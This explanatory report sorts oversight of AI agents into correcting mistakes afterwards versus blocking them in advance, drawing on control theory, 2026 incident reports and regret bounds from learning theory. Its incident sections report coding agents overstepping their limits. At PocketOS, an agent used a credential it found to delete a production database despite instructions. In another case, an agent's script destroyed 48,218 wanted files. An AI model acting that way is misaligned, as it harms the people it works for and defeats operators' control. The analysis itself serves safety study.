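# Sorting AI oversight methods by whether they correct mistakes afterwards or block them in advance

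## Two ways to deal with an AI agent's mistakes

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money. Suppose a company uses one to handle billing complaints. The agent enters a wrong figure in a price list, then sends one customer an email containing another customer's account details. An employee notices both mistakes an hour later. The company keeps the price list under version control, which means that software such as Git stores every earlier version of the file, so the employee can restore the old list with one command. But the customer has already read the email, and the company can't undo that. It can only apologise to the person whose details were sent and ask the recipient to delete the email.

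The edit and the email were both tool calls, which are single actions that an agent requests from a tool. People who oversee agents can deal with a bad tool call in two ways. An after-the-fact method lets the action happen and relies on finding and repairing its bad effects. A blocking method can stop a particular action before it takes effect. An after-the-fact method was enough for the price list, but only a blocking method could have kept the account details private.

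Whether to correct mistakes afterwards or block them in advance matters more for agents than it did for chatbots, whose bad answers mostly do harm when a person acts on them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an important difference between agents and earlier generative models is that agents act directly on their environment and on the systems they connect to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) states that because agents act autonomously, people find it harder to intervene before a failure causes harm.

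*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The price list meets all three conditions if no customer looked at it during that hour. The email fails the third as soon as it arrives, even if the company has copies of the earlier mailbox.

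Even undoing changes to a file is less simple than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi made an ordinary Git commit (a saved set of changes) and then ran Git's documented undo, which restored the branch, the staging area and the files. When a merge of two lines of work was still pending, the same undo lost the markers that recorded the merge. They tried only two small text files in each situation, so the result is weak evidence of how often undo fails, but it does show that somebody has to check whether an undo command restores everything.

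Writers disagree about whether a sent email is irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course in the middle of a task, pairs a sent email with a follow-up correction, and a booked ticket with a cancellation for a fee. It reserves "irreversible" for actions that have no such remedy or whose remedy costs too much. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. The stricter usage is safer here. An action is irreversible if the people responsible have no available way to restore the earlier state. A correction or refund is compensation, which is a new action that offsets an effect nobody can reverse. Compensation may be good enough for a wrong delivery date, but it is worth much less for leaked account details.

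### The main families of methods

Six families of methods come up again and again in work on overseeing agents, and the billing agent can illustrate all of them.

- Training on feedback changes the model itself. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Low ratings for careless emails should make the next one less likely.
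- An audit is a structured examination of a system or its records, before release or after use. Auditors might sample a month of the agent's emails and count the leaks.
- A monitor is a person or program that watches an agent's behaviour and flags problems.
- Undo covers rollback, which restores an earlier recorded state, as with the price list. Where rollback is impossible, compensation takes its place.
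- An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person or program allows it. The email would have sat in a queue until somebody had read it.
- Enforced limits put some actions out of the agent's reach altogether. Permissions could have denied the agent every account except the complaining customer's. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach, could have left it with no way to send email at all.

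Undo is the clearest example in this list of correcting mistakes afterwards, and gates and enforced limits are the clearest examples of blocking them in advance. A system can use both. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, takes a snapshot before any action that would overwrite or delete files, change settings or write to a database, so that operators can reverse the damage if every earlier check fails. It does not guarantee that operators can reverse emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services. For these, it relies more on checks before execution, and it recommends human approval for irreversible actions.

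### Control and oversight

The older terms control and oversight overlap much with this distinction, and people use both loosely. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) tried to define them precisely. They began with research on company boards, where some definitions treat control, monitoring and oversight as the same thing. From this research they drew a distinction in which whoever has control can start, limit or end an action, while whoever has oversight watches what others do without doing it directly.

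For AI systems, they combine this with two scales from earlier work on autonomous weapons. The first is time, divided into before, during and after operation. The second is level, which runs from technical mechanisms, through the people and procedures around the machine, to policy and governance. They define control as technical and operational measures that act before or during operation and aim to prevent failure. They define oversight as anything done after the fact, plus anything done at the level of policy or governance at any time.

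Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight is therefore similar to the one between blocking mistakes and correcting them afterwards, but not identical. A spending cap in the payment software is control, and it blocks overspending in advance. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search a system for failures, does not block anything by itself. Manheim and Homewood count it as oversight, even though it usually takes place before release.

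In one classification, oversight is active when people are closely involved, typically by watching the system in real time, and passive when their involvement is not ongoing. Oversight can also be preventative, remedial (correcting a failure) or non-reactive (gathering lessons from a failure without correcting it).

| Kind of oversight | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active, preventative | People look for failures before these do harm | A red team tests a model before release |
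| Active, remedial | People watch the output and deal with what is faulty | An inspector removes defective goods from a production line |
| Passive, preventative | Software raises an alert and a person steps in | Anomaly detection |
| Passive, remedial | Someone finds the error later and corrects it | A bank reverses a fraudulent payment |
| Passive, non-reactive | People record the failure so that others can learn from it | Accident and near-miss reports |

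According to Manheim and Homewood, all preventative oversight needs some control to act through. A red team's findings protect people only once developers change the model, restrict its use or monitor for the problem. An alert about an odd-looking email can prevent a leak only if somebody can hold the email. The alert must also come within the correction window, the time between an action and the point when its harm becomes permanent.

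Remedial oversight has a different weakness, which is that some damage cannot be repaired. Where no better measure of its effectiveness exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. In an invented example, reviewers read 90 per cent of an agent's emails, recognise 80 per cent of the bad ones they read, and can fully repair the damage from half of those they recognise. The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so they repair the damage from 36 per cent of the bad emails. For emails that leak private details, the remediation rate is close to zero, so the product is too, however much reviewers improve coverage and detection.

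Late detection still has benefits, though they go to people other than the customer whose details were disclosed. Manheim and Homewood note that it gives managers a reason to reduce risks in advance, lets the company avoid repeating the failure, and warns other companies.

### Where the system ends

Whether a method corrects mistakes or prevents them can depend on where we draw the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory where an automated line makes a product and a person at the end passes or rejects each item. If we treat the line as the system and the inspector as outside it, the inspection is remedial oversight, because the line has already made any defect the inspector finds. But we can equally well treat the line and the inspector as one system. Nothing leaves that system until the inspector has passed it, so the same inspection is now control, and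 it prevents failure.

Both descriptions apply to the same factory. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice between them to the factory's management, but add that the choice can affect how the company then manages the check.

Software has the same ambiguity. A language model may begin to produce an unacceptable answer in its written reasoning and discard it before the final reply. If we judge only the underlying model, it produced a bad output and corrected it later, but if we judge the complete product, the correction came before anything reached the user. Manheim and Homewood prefer to judge the complete product. They classify RLHF as control for similar reasons, though that classification is open to dispute.

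Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, also reach the boundary problem, but by asking what part a human plays in a decision. They call a human a "gate" if the process cannot do without their contribution, and a "switch" if they can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. The same person can be a gate for one process and a switch for another. In their example, a self-driving car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes but chooses its own route around traffic, so the driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing. For emergency braking the driver is neither, because the car brakes faster than anyone could react, and the most a human can do is adjust the braking thresholds beforehand.

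Two questions in Baum and Laux's analysis apply directly to agents. The first is whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, regardless of how much time passes. If the billing agent's emails wait overnight for a morning review, the review can still stop them, even though it comes hours after the agent wrote them. The second is what happens when the human does nothing. An approval request that nobody reads leaves the email unsent, while a notice that the email will go out in ten minutes unless somebody objects lets it go out. Both arrangements can block the email, but only the approval request does so when the reviewer doesn't respond.

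People use the word "oversight" to mean different things, so a company can truthfully report that its agents are under human oversight without saying whether anyone could have stopped the email. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) treats human oversight as a safety layer that ideally prevents bad outcomes, which is nearly the reverse of Manheim and Homewood's emphasis. EU law also leans toward prevention. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the human overseers of a high-risk system be able to override its output and stop it (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026), though the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit decisions.

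The rest of this report therefore sorts methods relative to a particular harm. A method blocks a harm if it can stop the action before that harm occurs, and it is after-the-fact for any harm that has already occurred when the method begins to work. In the factory, the same inspection is after-the-fact if the harm is wasted material, but blocking if the harm is a defective product reaching a buyer. The classification no longer depends on where the company draws the system's boundary.

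The rule also addresses the common argument that audits prevent harm because they lead companies to adopt better rules. If an audit on Friday uncovers Monday's leak and the company responds by restricting which accounts the agent can open, the audit was after-the-fact for the customer affected on Monday. The new restriction, not the audit, protects next week's customers, who would have no protection if the company had filed the audit and changed nothing.

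The rule requires somebody to say what the harm is and when it occurs, and people can reasonably disagree. An email that leaks information might do its harm when the agent sends it, when it arrives or when someone reads it. If the mail system holds outgoing messages for thirty seconds, cancelling the email in that time blocks the leak under any of these views. Deleting it from the recipient's inbox before anyone has opened it is harder to classify, because that blocks the harm only if the harm occurs when someone reads the email.

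Many real arrangements mix the two kinds. Control protocols, which are arrangements for using a model that may not be trustworthy, can combine after-the-fact and blocking methods, since *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes them as including ways to detect unsafe actions and to prevent them. The ten principles for managing agents that Casper and Mindermann report are also a mixture. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, limits harm in advance, while auditability helps people work out later what happened. Casper and Mindermann also warn against relying on prevention alone. They write that growing numbers of incidents have shown its gaps, and the 2026 edition accordingly makes society's ability to withstand failures a separate research area.

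## When a mistake can still be corrected

Prevention has gaps, so some bad tool calls will take effect, and people then need to know whether they can still put things right. An after-the-fact method works for a particular harm only if someone detects the harm, responds before the correction window closes, and has a repair that works. If D is the time needed to detect the harm, R the time needed to respond and W the correction window, the timing condition is

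D + R < W

The left-hand side is the latency. Suppose the billing agent charges a customer twice at 2 pm, and the payment company lets merchants cancel any charge until midnight, so the window is ten hours. If a clerk finds the duplicate at 6 pm and takes an hour to cancel it, the latency is five hours and no money leaves the customer's account for the duplicate. If the clerk finds it the next morning, it is too late to cancel the charge and the clerk has to send a refund.

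Cancelling the charge before midnight restores the earlier state. The refund only compensates, because the customer has had to manage without the money. If the missing money made a rent payment fail and the customer lost the flat, that effect may be permanent, whatever the clerk does about the charge. One tool call can have all three kinds of effect, so the test has to be applied to each harm separately.

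Average latency is a poor guide to whether a mistake can be corrected in time. A clerk who usually needs five hours but is away every Friday will miss the deadline every Friday. Manheim and Homewood's product of coverage, detection and remediation has no separate term for time, but detection that comes too late lowers the remediation rate, and therefore the product.

The correction window depends on the circumstances around an action as well as the action itself. Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for undo all concern these circumstances, and two incidents in 2026 show how much they matter.

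### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent deleted his company's live database on 24 April 2026. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions. A single request took nine seconds to remove the database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

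Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. The newest backup he could use was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails as customers arrived to collect cars.

After Crane published his account, Railway restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the time to recovery at two days, but TechRound reports that Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, said the work took about 30 minutes once engineers began.

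In Railway's own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's request had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Repair was therefore possible throughout, but Crane could not see that or do it himself. Because he needed Railway's help, PocketOS had no undo by Waghmare and Sufi's standard.

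The incident passes the correction-window test for the lost records, because the off-site copies lasted longer than the minutes it took to detect the loss and the roughly two days it took to respond. It fails the test for Saturday's rentals, because recovering a booking later did not help a customer whose booking a business could not find that morning. The business could still offer that customer a refund or a discount.

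The time available to correct the mistake also depended on how the agent deleted the volume. Abdelwahab writes that someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would probably have let him save Saturday's bookings as well. Railway has since applied the same delay to deletions through the programming interface and has also delayed the deletion of backups.

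Other Railway customers have had less encouraging answers. In the forum post *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux, a customer on a cheaper plan without backups, described how an agent had connected a new service to the wrong database and overwritten it. Railway replied automatically that it does not restore data after user-initiated actions of this kind. Another customer, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and asked for the same search of the disaster backups. These are customers' own accounts, and an automated refusal does not prove that no copy existed. Still, a customer who relies on the host's private backups can recover data from them only if the host agrees to use them.

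### The 48,000 files

The second incident became public in September 2026 through a Reddit post that the site no longer shows. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, as Antipov (2026) points out in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, but the developer's technical account is detailed and its numbers are consistent with each other.

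The project analysed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had given the agent eleven repair tasks, and the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project in which the agent could test changes without touching the originals. Antipov writes that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to clear out the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the working project and deleted what it found there. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the other 48,218 were files the developer wanted to keep.

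At an even rate, that is about 468 wanted files a second, so a developer who was watching and stopped the script after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,600.

The agent told the developer to stop and read, and said it had broken something, but the script had already finished. Even an instant warning after the deletion would have been little use, because the deletion had also reached the folder where Git keeps a project's history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. InternetUA reports that Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names whose contents were gone. Reddit users suggested recovery software and Windows shadow copies, which are snapshots the operating system sometimes keeps. None of the reports mentions a successful recovery, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes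 the file history as unrecoverable.

Detection was fast in both incidents. The outcomes differed because Railway had a copy that the deletion could not reach and the developer, as far as anyone has reported, did not. A smaller case from November 2026 supports this reading. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of his lecture notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that the files were later recovered through Dropbox, an online storage service.

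Even without a backup, a deleted file may be recoverable for a while. Deleting a file usually just marks its disk space as free, and the contents remain until something overwrites or clears them. A user replying in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C* therefore advises people to stop writing to the disk immediately. The same user says recovery is much more likely on hard disks than on solid-state drives, which use TRIM to clear freed space. Recovery can therefore depend on the hardware and on whether the owner installs new software on the same drive after the loss. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a report that is also unverified, a user who blamed OpenAI's coding agent for the loss of about 240 gigabytes wrote that four recovery tools had failed.

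### How often agents do something irreversible

Incidents like these attract attention because they are dramatic, and we can't infer from them how common irreversible actions are. The best available figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers' software uses to access its models, and had Claude classify each call from its context.

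| What Claude inferred about the calls | Share |
|---|---|
| The action appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| A human appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| The work was software engineering | nearly 50% |

Even at 0.8 per cent, a million calls would include 8,000 irreversible actions. If humans were involved in these as often as in calls generally, which may not be so, about 2,160 would have gone ahead with no human involved. Most irreversible actions are harmless. Most emails to customers, for example, are sent intentionally. But if one in a hundred of these actions were a mistake, there would be 80 mistakes that nobody could reverse.

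The 0.8 per cent figure may be inaccurate because Claude classified the calls, and even a small error rate matters a lot when what is being counted is rare. If Claude wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, that would add almost 5,000 false cases per million calls. Errors in the other direction would hide real cases. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting customer data by hand. They found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figure for human involvement as an upper bound.

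Claude also judged each call in isolation, and the two deletions show that a call alone may not reveal whether its effects can be reversed. The request that removed PocketOS's database would have been the same whether or not Railway held a copy at another site. The script that destroyed the 48,218 files was meant to clear out a disposable copy, so anyone who read only the call and its stated purpose could easily have classed it as reversible. The study therefore measures how many actions looked irreversible from the context of the call, and the number that were actually irreversible may differ.

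The overall average also depends on the mix of work, because sampling by tool call gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit the same files. An agent like the one in the billing example might make ten calls per complaint, the last of which sends an email, so 10 per cent of its calls would be irreversible. The overall average is of very little use for judging an agent like that.

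Anthropic could see only its own customers' traffic, from late 2025 to early 2026, and often could not tell real actions from simulated ones. Some of the calls that looked most dangerous were probably security tests. Customers may also have people review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot observe it. These gaps bias the figures in different directions, so 0.8 per cent is only a rough indication that irreversible actions are a small share of a very large number of actions.

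### From approving to interrupting

The same study also compares how new and experienced users supervise agents. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

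Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now let it work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that oversight requires people to be able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This is plausible, but the data could have other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and some of the rise in auto-approval may just come from people changing a default they never liked.

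By the correction-window test, these users have moved from blocking mistakes towards correcting them afterwards. An interruption blocks whatever the agent has not yet done, but the user has to rely on repairing what it has already done. This is often sensible for ordinary programming, where the window is long because, as Anthropic notes, people can test, compare and review software before releasing it. It is a bad choice when the action takes nine seconds and no copy exists elsewhere. The study counts interruptions, but not how many came in time. About a third of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

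Longer turns let an agent do more before anyone checks. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. On the public API, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent for the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

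An agent can also stop and ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps only if the agent recognises that it is unsure. The agent at PocketOS was under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone requested them, but it deleted the volume without asking. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Such explanations are not reliable evidence of what caused an action, but this one fits what happened.

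### Knowing in advance

Some people conclude from cases like these that governance should move from correcting harm to preventing it once the harm becomes effectively irreversible. Audits, penalties and model updates help only if the harm can still be repaired or a repeat can be prevented. The principle is hard to dispute, but applying it requires knowing in advance which actions will be irreversible.

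People misjudged the two deletions in opposite ways. More than a day after the PocketOS deletion, the founder had good reason to fear that three months of data were permanently lost, but they were not. The developer with the mirror had good reason to think the agent was deleting a copy that nobody needed, and was also wrong.

A cautious rule would count an action as reversible only if a copy exists outside the agent's reach and somebody has already practised restoring from it. This rule would have classed the PocketOS deletion as irreversible, which would have been wrong about the database but right about Saturday's bookings. It would also class many harmless actions as irreversible, and a company that blocked all of them would lose much of the benefit of using an agent. The rule helps even less with harms outside computers. Nobody can practise retracting a false accusation, and the accused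 person learns whether people believe the correction only after the accusation has spread.

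## The mathematics of repairable and unrepairable mistakes

Learning theory, the mathematical study of systems that improve with experience, gives conditions under which correcting mistakes afterwards is good enough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the most favourable case in 2021. In this "low-stakes" setting, people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and only about its average behaviour over a long time. The billing agent would fit if the worst it could do was charge a customer slightly too much. The company would refund the money, retrain the agent on its mistakes and expect fewer next month.

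Three quantities describe the setting.

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any one decision can cost.
- k is the number of decisions the agent makes before retraining catches up with a mistake. It is latency, counted in decisions instead of hours.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The measure of success is regret, how much worse a learner does than a reference policy over the same period. Christiano's reference policy is an aligned model, roughly as capable as the agent, that does what its operators want. The aim is to keep total regret to at most a fixed multiple of ρk√T. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) adopt the same definition for a proposed AI research agent. They call a setting low-stakes when ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small relative to the total value at stake.

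The definition of ρ already allows for repair, because it compares futures that differ in one decision and assumes that every later decision is good. If the agent charges a customer twice and then promptly cancels the duplicate, the mistake does almost no harm. If it emails one customer's details to another, the harm remains large whatever it decides later. An irreversible action therefore has a large ρ in this theory if its effect is also serious.

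### Why regret can stay small

Christiano's argument compares a series of histories in which the agent's decisions replace an aligned model's, one at a time. In the first history, the aligned model makes all T decisions. In the second, the agent makes the first decision and the aligned model makes the rest. In the third, the agent makes the first two, and so on until the agent makes them all. Total regret is the difference in value between the first history and the last, which equals the sum of the T differences between neighbouring histories.

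Neighbouring histories diverge at a single decision, so no difference between them is larger than ρ. Training can also reduce each difference, if the developers can measure how good each decision was. Total regret then depends on how quickly training brings the agent's decisions up to the standard of the aligned model's. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model slightly after each batch of examples. With this method, total regret provably grows only in proportion to √T, so regret per decision falls towards zero as T grows.

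That proof needs convex losses. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did. It is convex if its graph over the model's settings is shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and gradient descent can get stuck somewhere worse than the best setting. Christiano acknowledged this gap and replied informally that if gradient descent cannot find the best settings, that handicaps the aligned model as well as the agent, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the assumption that an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one.

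Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, closed part of the gap by proving that the loss of an extremely wide network, one with a huge number of units in each layer, is nearly convex close to the network's starting point. Regret is then of order √T, plus a small amount per decision that shrinks as the network gets wider. But to guarantee half the average regret, the theorem requires a network 64 times as wide. The required width also grows as the 36th power of the number of arbitrary examples the network must be able to fit, so ten examples require a width of around 10³⁶, ignoring constants, which nobody could build. Real networks may well have low regret, but this theorem does not establish it.

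### Putting numbers in

Suppose the billing agent makes a million decisions, each costing at most £100, and retraining lags ten decisions behind. Ignoring constants, the bound is 100 × 10 × 1,000, which is £1 million, or £1 a decision. An agent that never learned could lose £100 on every decision, or £100 million in total, so the bound is an improvement. If retraining lags 1,000 decisions behind, the bound rises to £100 million, the same as for an agent that never learns.

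Christiano's bound beats the trivial one only when k is smaller than √T. If the agent makes 500 decisions a day and the company retrains it once a week, k is 3,500, and the bound is of no use until the agent has made more than 12 million decisions, which would take about 67 years. If a hundred copies run at once, they all keep working while they wait for retraining, so k is a hundred times larger and the required T is 10,000 times larger. The copies together make decisions only a hundred times faster, so the wait grows to about 6,700 years.

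For convex losses, this is too pessimistic about delay. For a learner that sees the result of each decision τ rounds late, the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives the best achievable regret as order √(τT), which grows with the square root of the delay. With a lag of 1,000 decisions, the bound is about £3.2 million instead of £100 million. For the company that retrains weekly, the bound is better than the trivial one after the first week.

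| Worst single decision (ρ) | Lag (k) | Trivial worst case (ρT) | Christiano's bound (ρk√T) | Bound for convex losses (ρ√(kT)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 10 | £100 million | £1 million | £0.3 million |
| £100 | 1,000 | £100 million | £100 million | £3.2 million |
| £1 billion | 10 | £1,000 trillion | £10 trillion | £3.2 trillion |

Delays also vary in practice. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) covers this case. Delay adds regret of the order of the square root of the total delay, so a few very late results do little harm if the rest arrive promptly. A single late response does more harm when a mistake must be corrected within a limited time, but this theory has no deadlines. It assumes that every loss is limited in size and that later good decisions can make up for it.

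The same work also covers a learner that finds out only what its own decision cost, not what the alternatives would have cost. This is closer to the position of a company reviewing its agent's record. Learning then costs more, with a term that grows as T to the power ¾. For a million decisions costing at most £100 each, that term alone is about £3.2 million, again ignoring constants.

In the last row of the table, one of the million decisions could cost £1 billion. Because ρ is a maximum, that one decision sets its value for all the others, and the bound becomes £10 trillion, or £10 million a decision. The agent will probably lose far less than this, but that doesn't follow from the bound. Waiting for the average to improve doesn't help either, because bringing Christiano's bound back down to £1 a decision would take 10²⁰ decisions, or about three million years at a million decisions a second.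 Retraining can correct the agent only after somebody has paid for a mistake, and here a single mistake could ruin the company.

The company can instead block the agent from making the £1 billion decision. ρ then falls back to £100, and the £1 million bound applies again. Low stakes are a property of the environment, and a blocking method can create them. An after-the-fact method can then deal with the mistakes that remain.

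Buhl and colleagues design an environment in which a research agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, and sends out something like a research paper. Its developers then reset the datacentre. They also adjust their regret bound for imperfect training. If training settles on an agent that still errs in a fraction ε′ of cases, regret has an extra term of order ρε′T. With ρ at £100 and ε′ at 1 per cent, this adds £1 of regret per decision, however long the agent runs.

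All of this depends on knowing ρ. At PocketOS, an estimate based on the agent's assigned task would have been far too low, because the agent found a token that could delete the live database. Any estimate has to cover everything the agent can reach, including things its operators have forgotten.

### When risks multiply

When gains and losses are added, a later gain can offset an earlier loss. Addition is the wrong arithmetic if the earlier mistake ends the enterprise. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply payoffs instead of adding them. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. The payoff from each decision is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that decision, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the probability of avoiding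 catastrophe across all decisions.

An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe on each decision has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, chance of avoiding it over 1,000 decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance is about one in 22,000. For a 99 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 decisions, the risk on each can be only about one in 100,000, and for a million decisions, about one in 100 million. The acceptable risk per decision is roughly inversely proportional to the number of decisions.

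This changes what counts as successful learning. In standard theory, learning succeeds if regret is sublinear, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, so the average regret per decision goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues require subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as T grows. The table compares three learners whose risk on each decision depends on T. The reference policy is perfectly safe.

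| Decisions (T) | Chance of no catastrophe at risk 1/√T each | At risk 1/T each | At risk 1/(T√T) each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.37 | 0.999 |

With a risk of 1/√T per decision, the average risk falls towards zero, but catastrophe still becomes almost certain. This learner would count as a success under standard theory. Only the learner in the last column has subconstant regret. Total risk can fall as the number of decisions rises because the comparison is between separate deployments of different lengths, and a learner that expects a longer deployment has to be more careful from its first decision. Within any one deployment, each new decision can only add to the risk already run.

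### Too few questions

An agent cannot learn which actions are catastrophic by trying them. Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the agent's current situation. The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was. Plaut and colleagues also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so the fraction of decisions where it asks for help should go to zero as the time horizon T grows.

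The first theorem is that this is impossible in general. For any algorithm that asks for help in a share of situations that goes to zero, there are worst cases in which its regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it. This holds even if the agent knows in advance every situation it will face.

The proof relies on many small risks adding up. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, with that range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In every section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and which one is safe varies between sections with no pattern. An agent that makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. There it can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time, or roughly 450,000 times. If a wrong action carries a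 risk of at most one in 20,000, and half that on average, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

This is a worst case, in which the rule for safe behaviour is extremely complicated. The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety in all environments for an agent that rarely asks for help, but it does not predict that such an agent will cause a disaster in an ordinary office. Anyone who claims that a particular agent can safely stop asking therefore has to explain what makes its environment easier than this one.

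### Acting in familiar situations

Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm that works when the mentor's behaviour is learnable. The agent starts with a set of candidate policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and gives each one the same weight. For each decision it goes through these steps:

1. On a small random share of decisions, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
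2. On other decisions, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes the action that candidate proposes.
3. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If that situation is similar enough, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the advice and remembers it.

Adjusting the weights keeps the number of mistakes down, and checking for similarity limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The similarity threshold also becomes stricter for longer deployments, which allows total risk to fall. If a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, the threshold is about 0.002 for 10,000 decisions and 0.0001 for a million.

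The agent asks before it acts, so this is a blocking method. It resembles an approval gate, except that the agent decides when to stop and wait.

The guarantee needs three main assumptions. One is that the mentor is safe enough, because regret only compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor is 99.9 per cent safe per decision, an agent with no regret still has only a 37 per cent chance of making 1,000 decisions safely. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest perhaps avoiding applications where no such mentor exists.

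The mentor's policy must also be learnable, which roughly means that it comes from a known family of rules that is not too complicated. A policy of approving every refund below a fixed sum is learnable, provided that nobody picks the amounts to confuse the learner, but one whose answers flip unpredictably from one amount to the next is not.

The remaining assumption is local generalization, which means what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, there is a constant L such that copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance d changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d. The agent does not need to know L, but it needs to measure the distance between situations.

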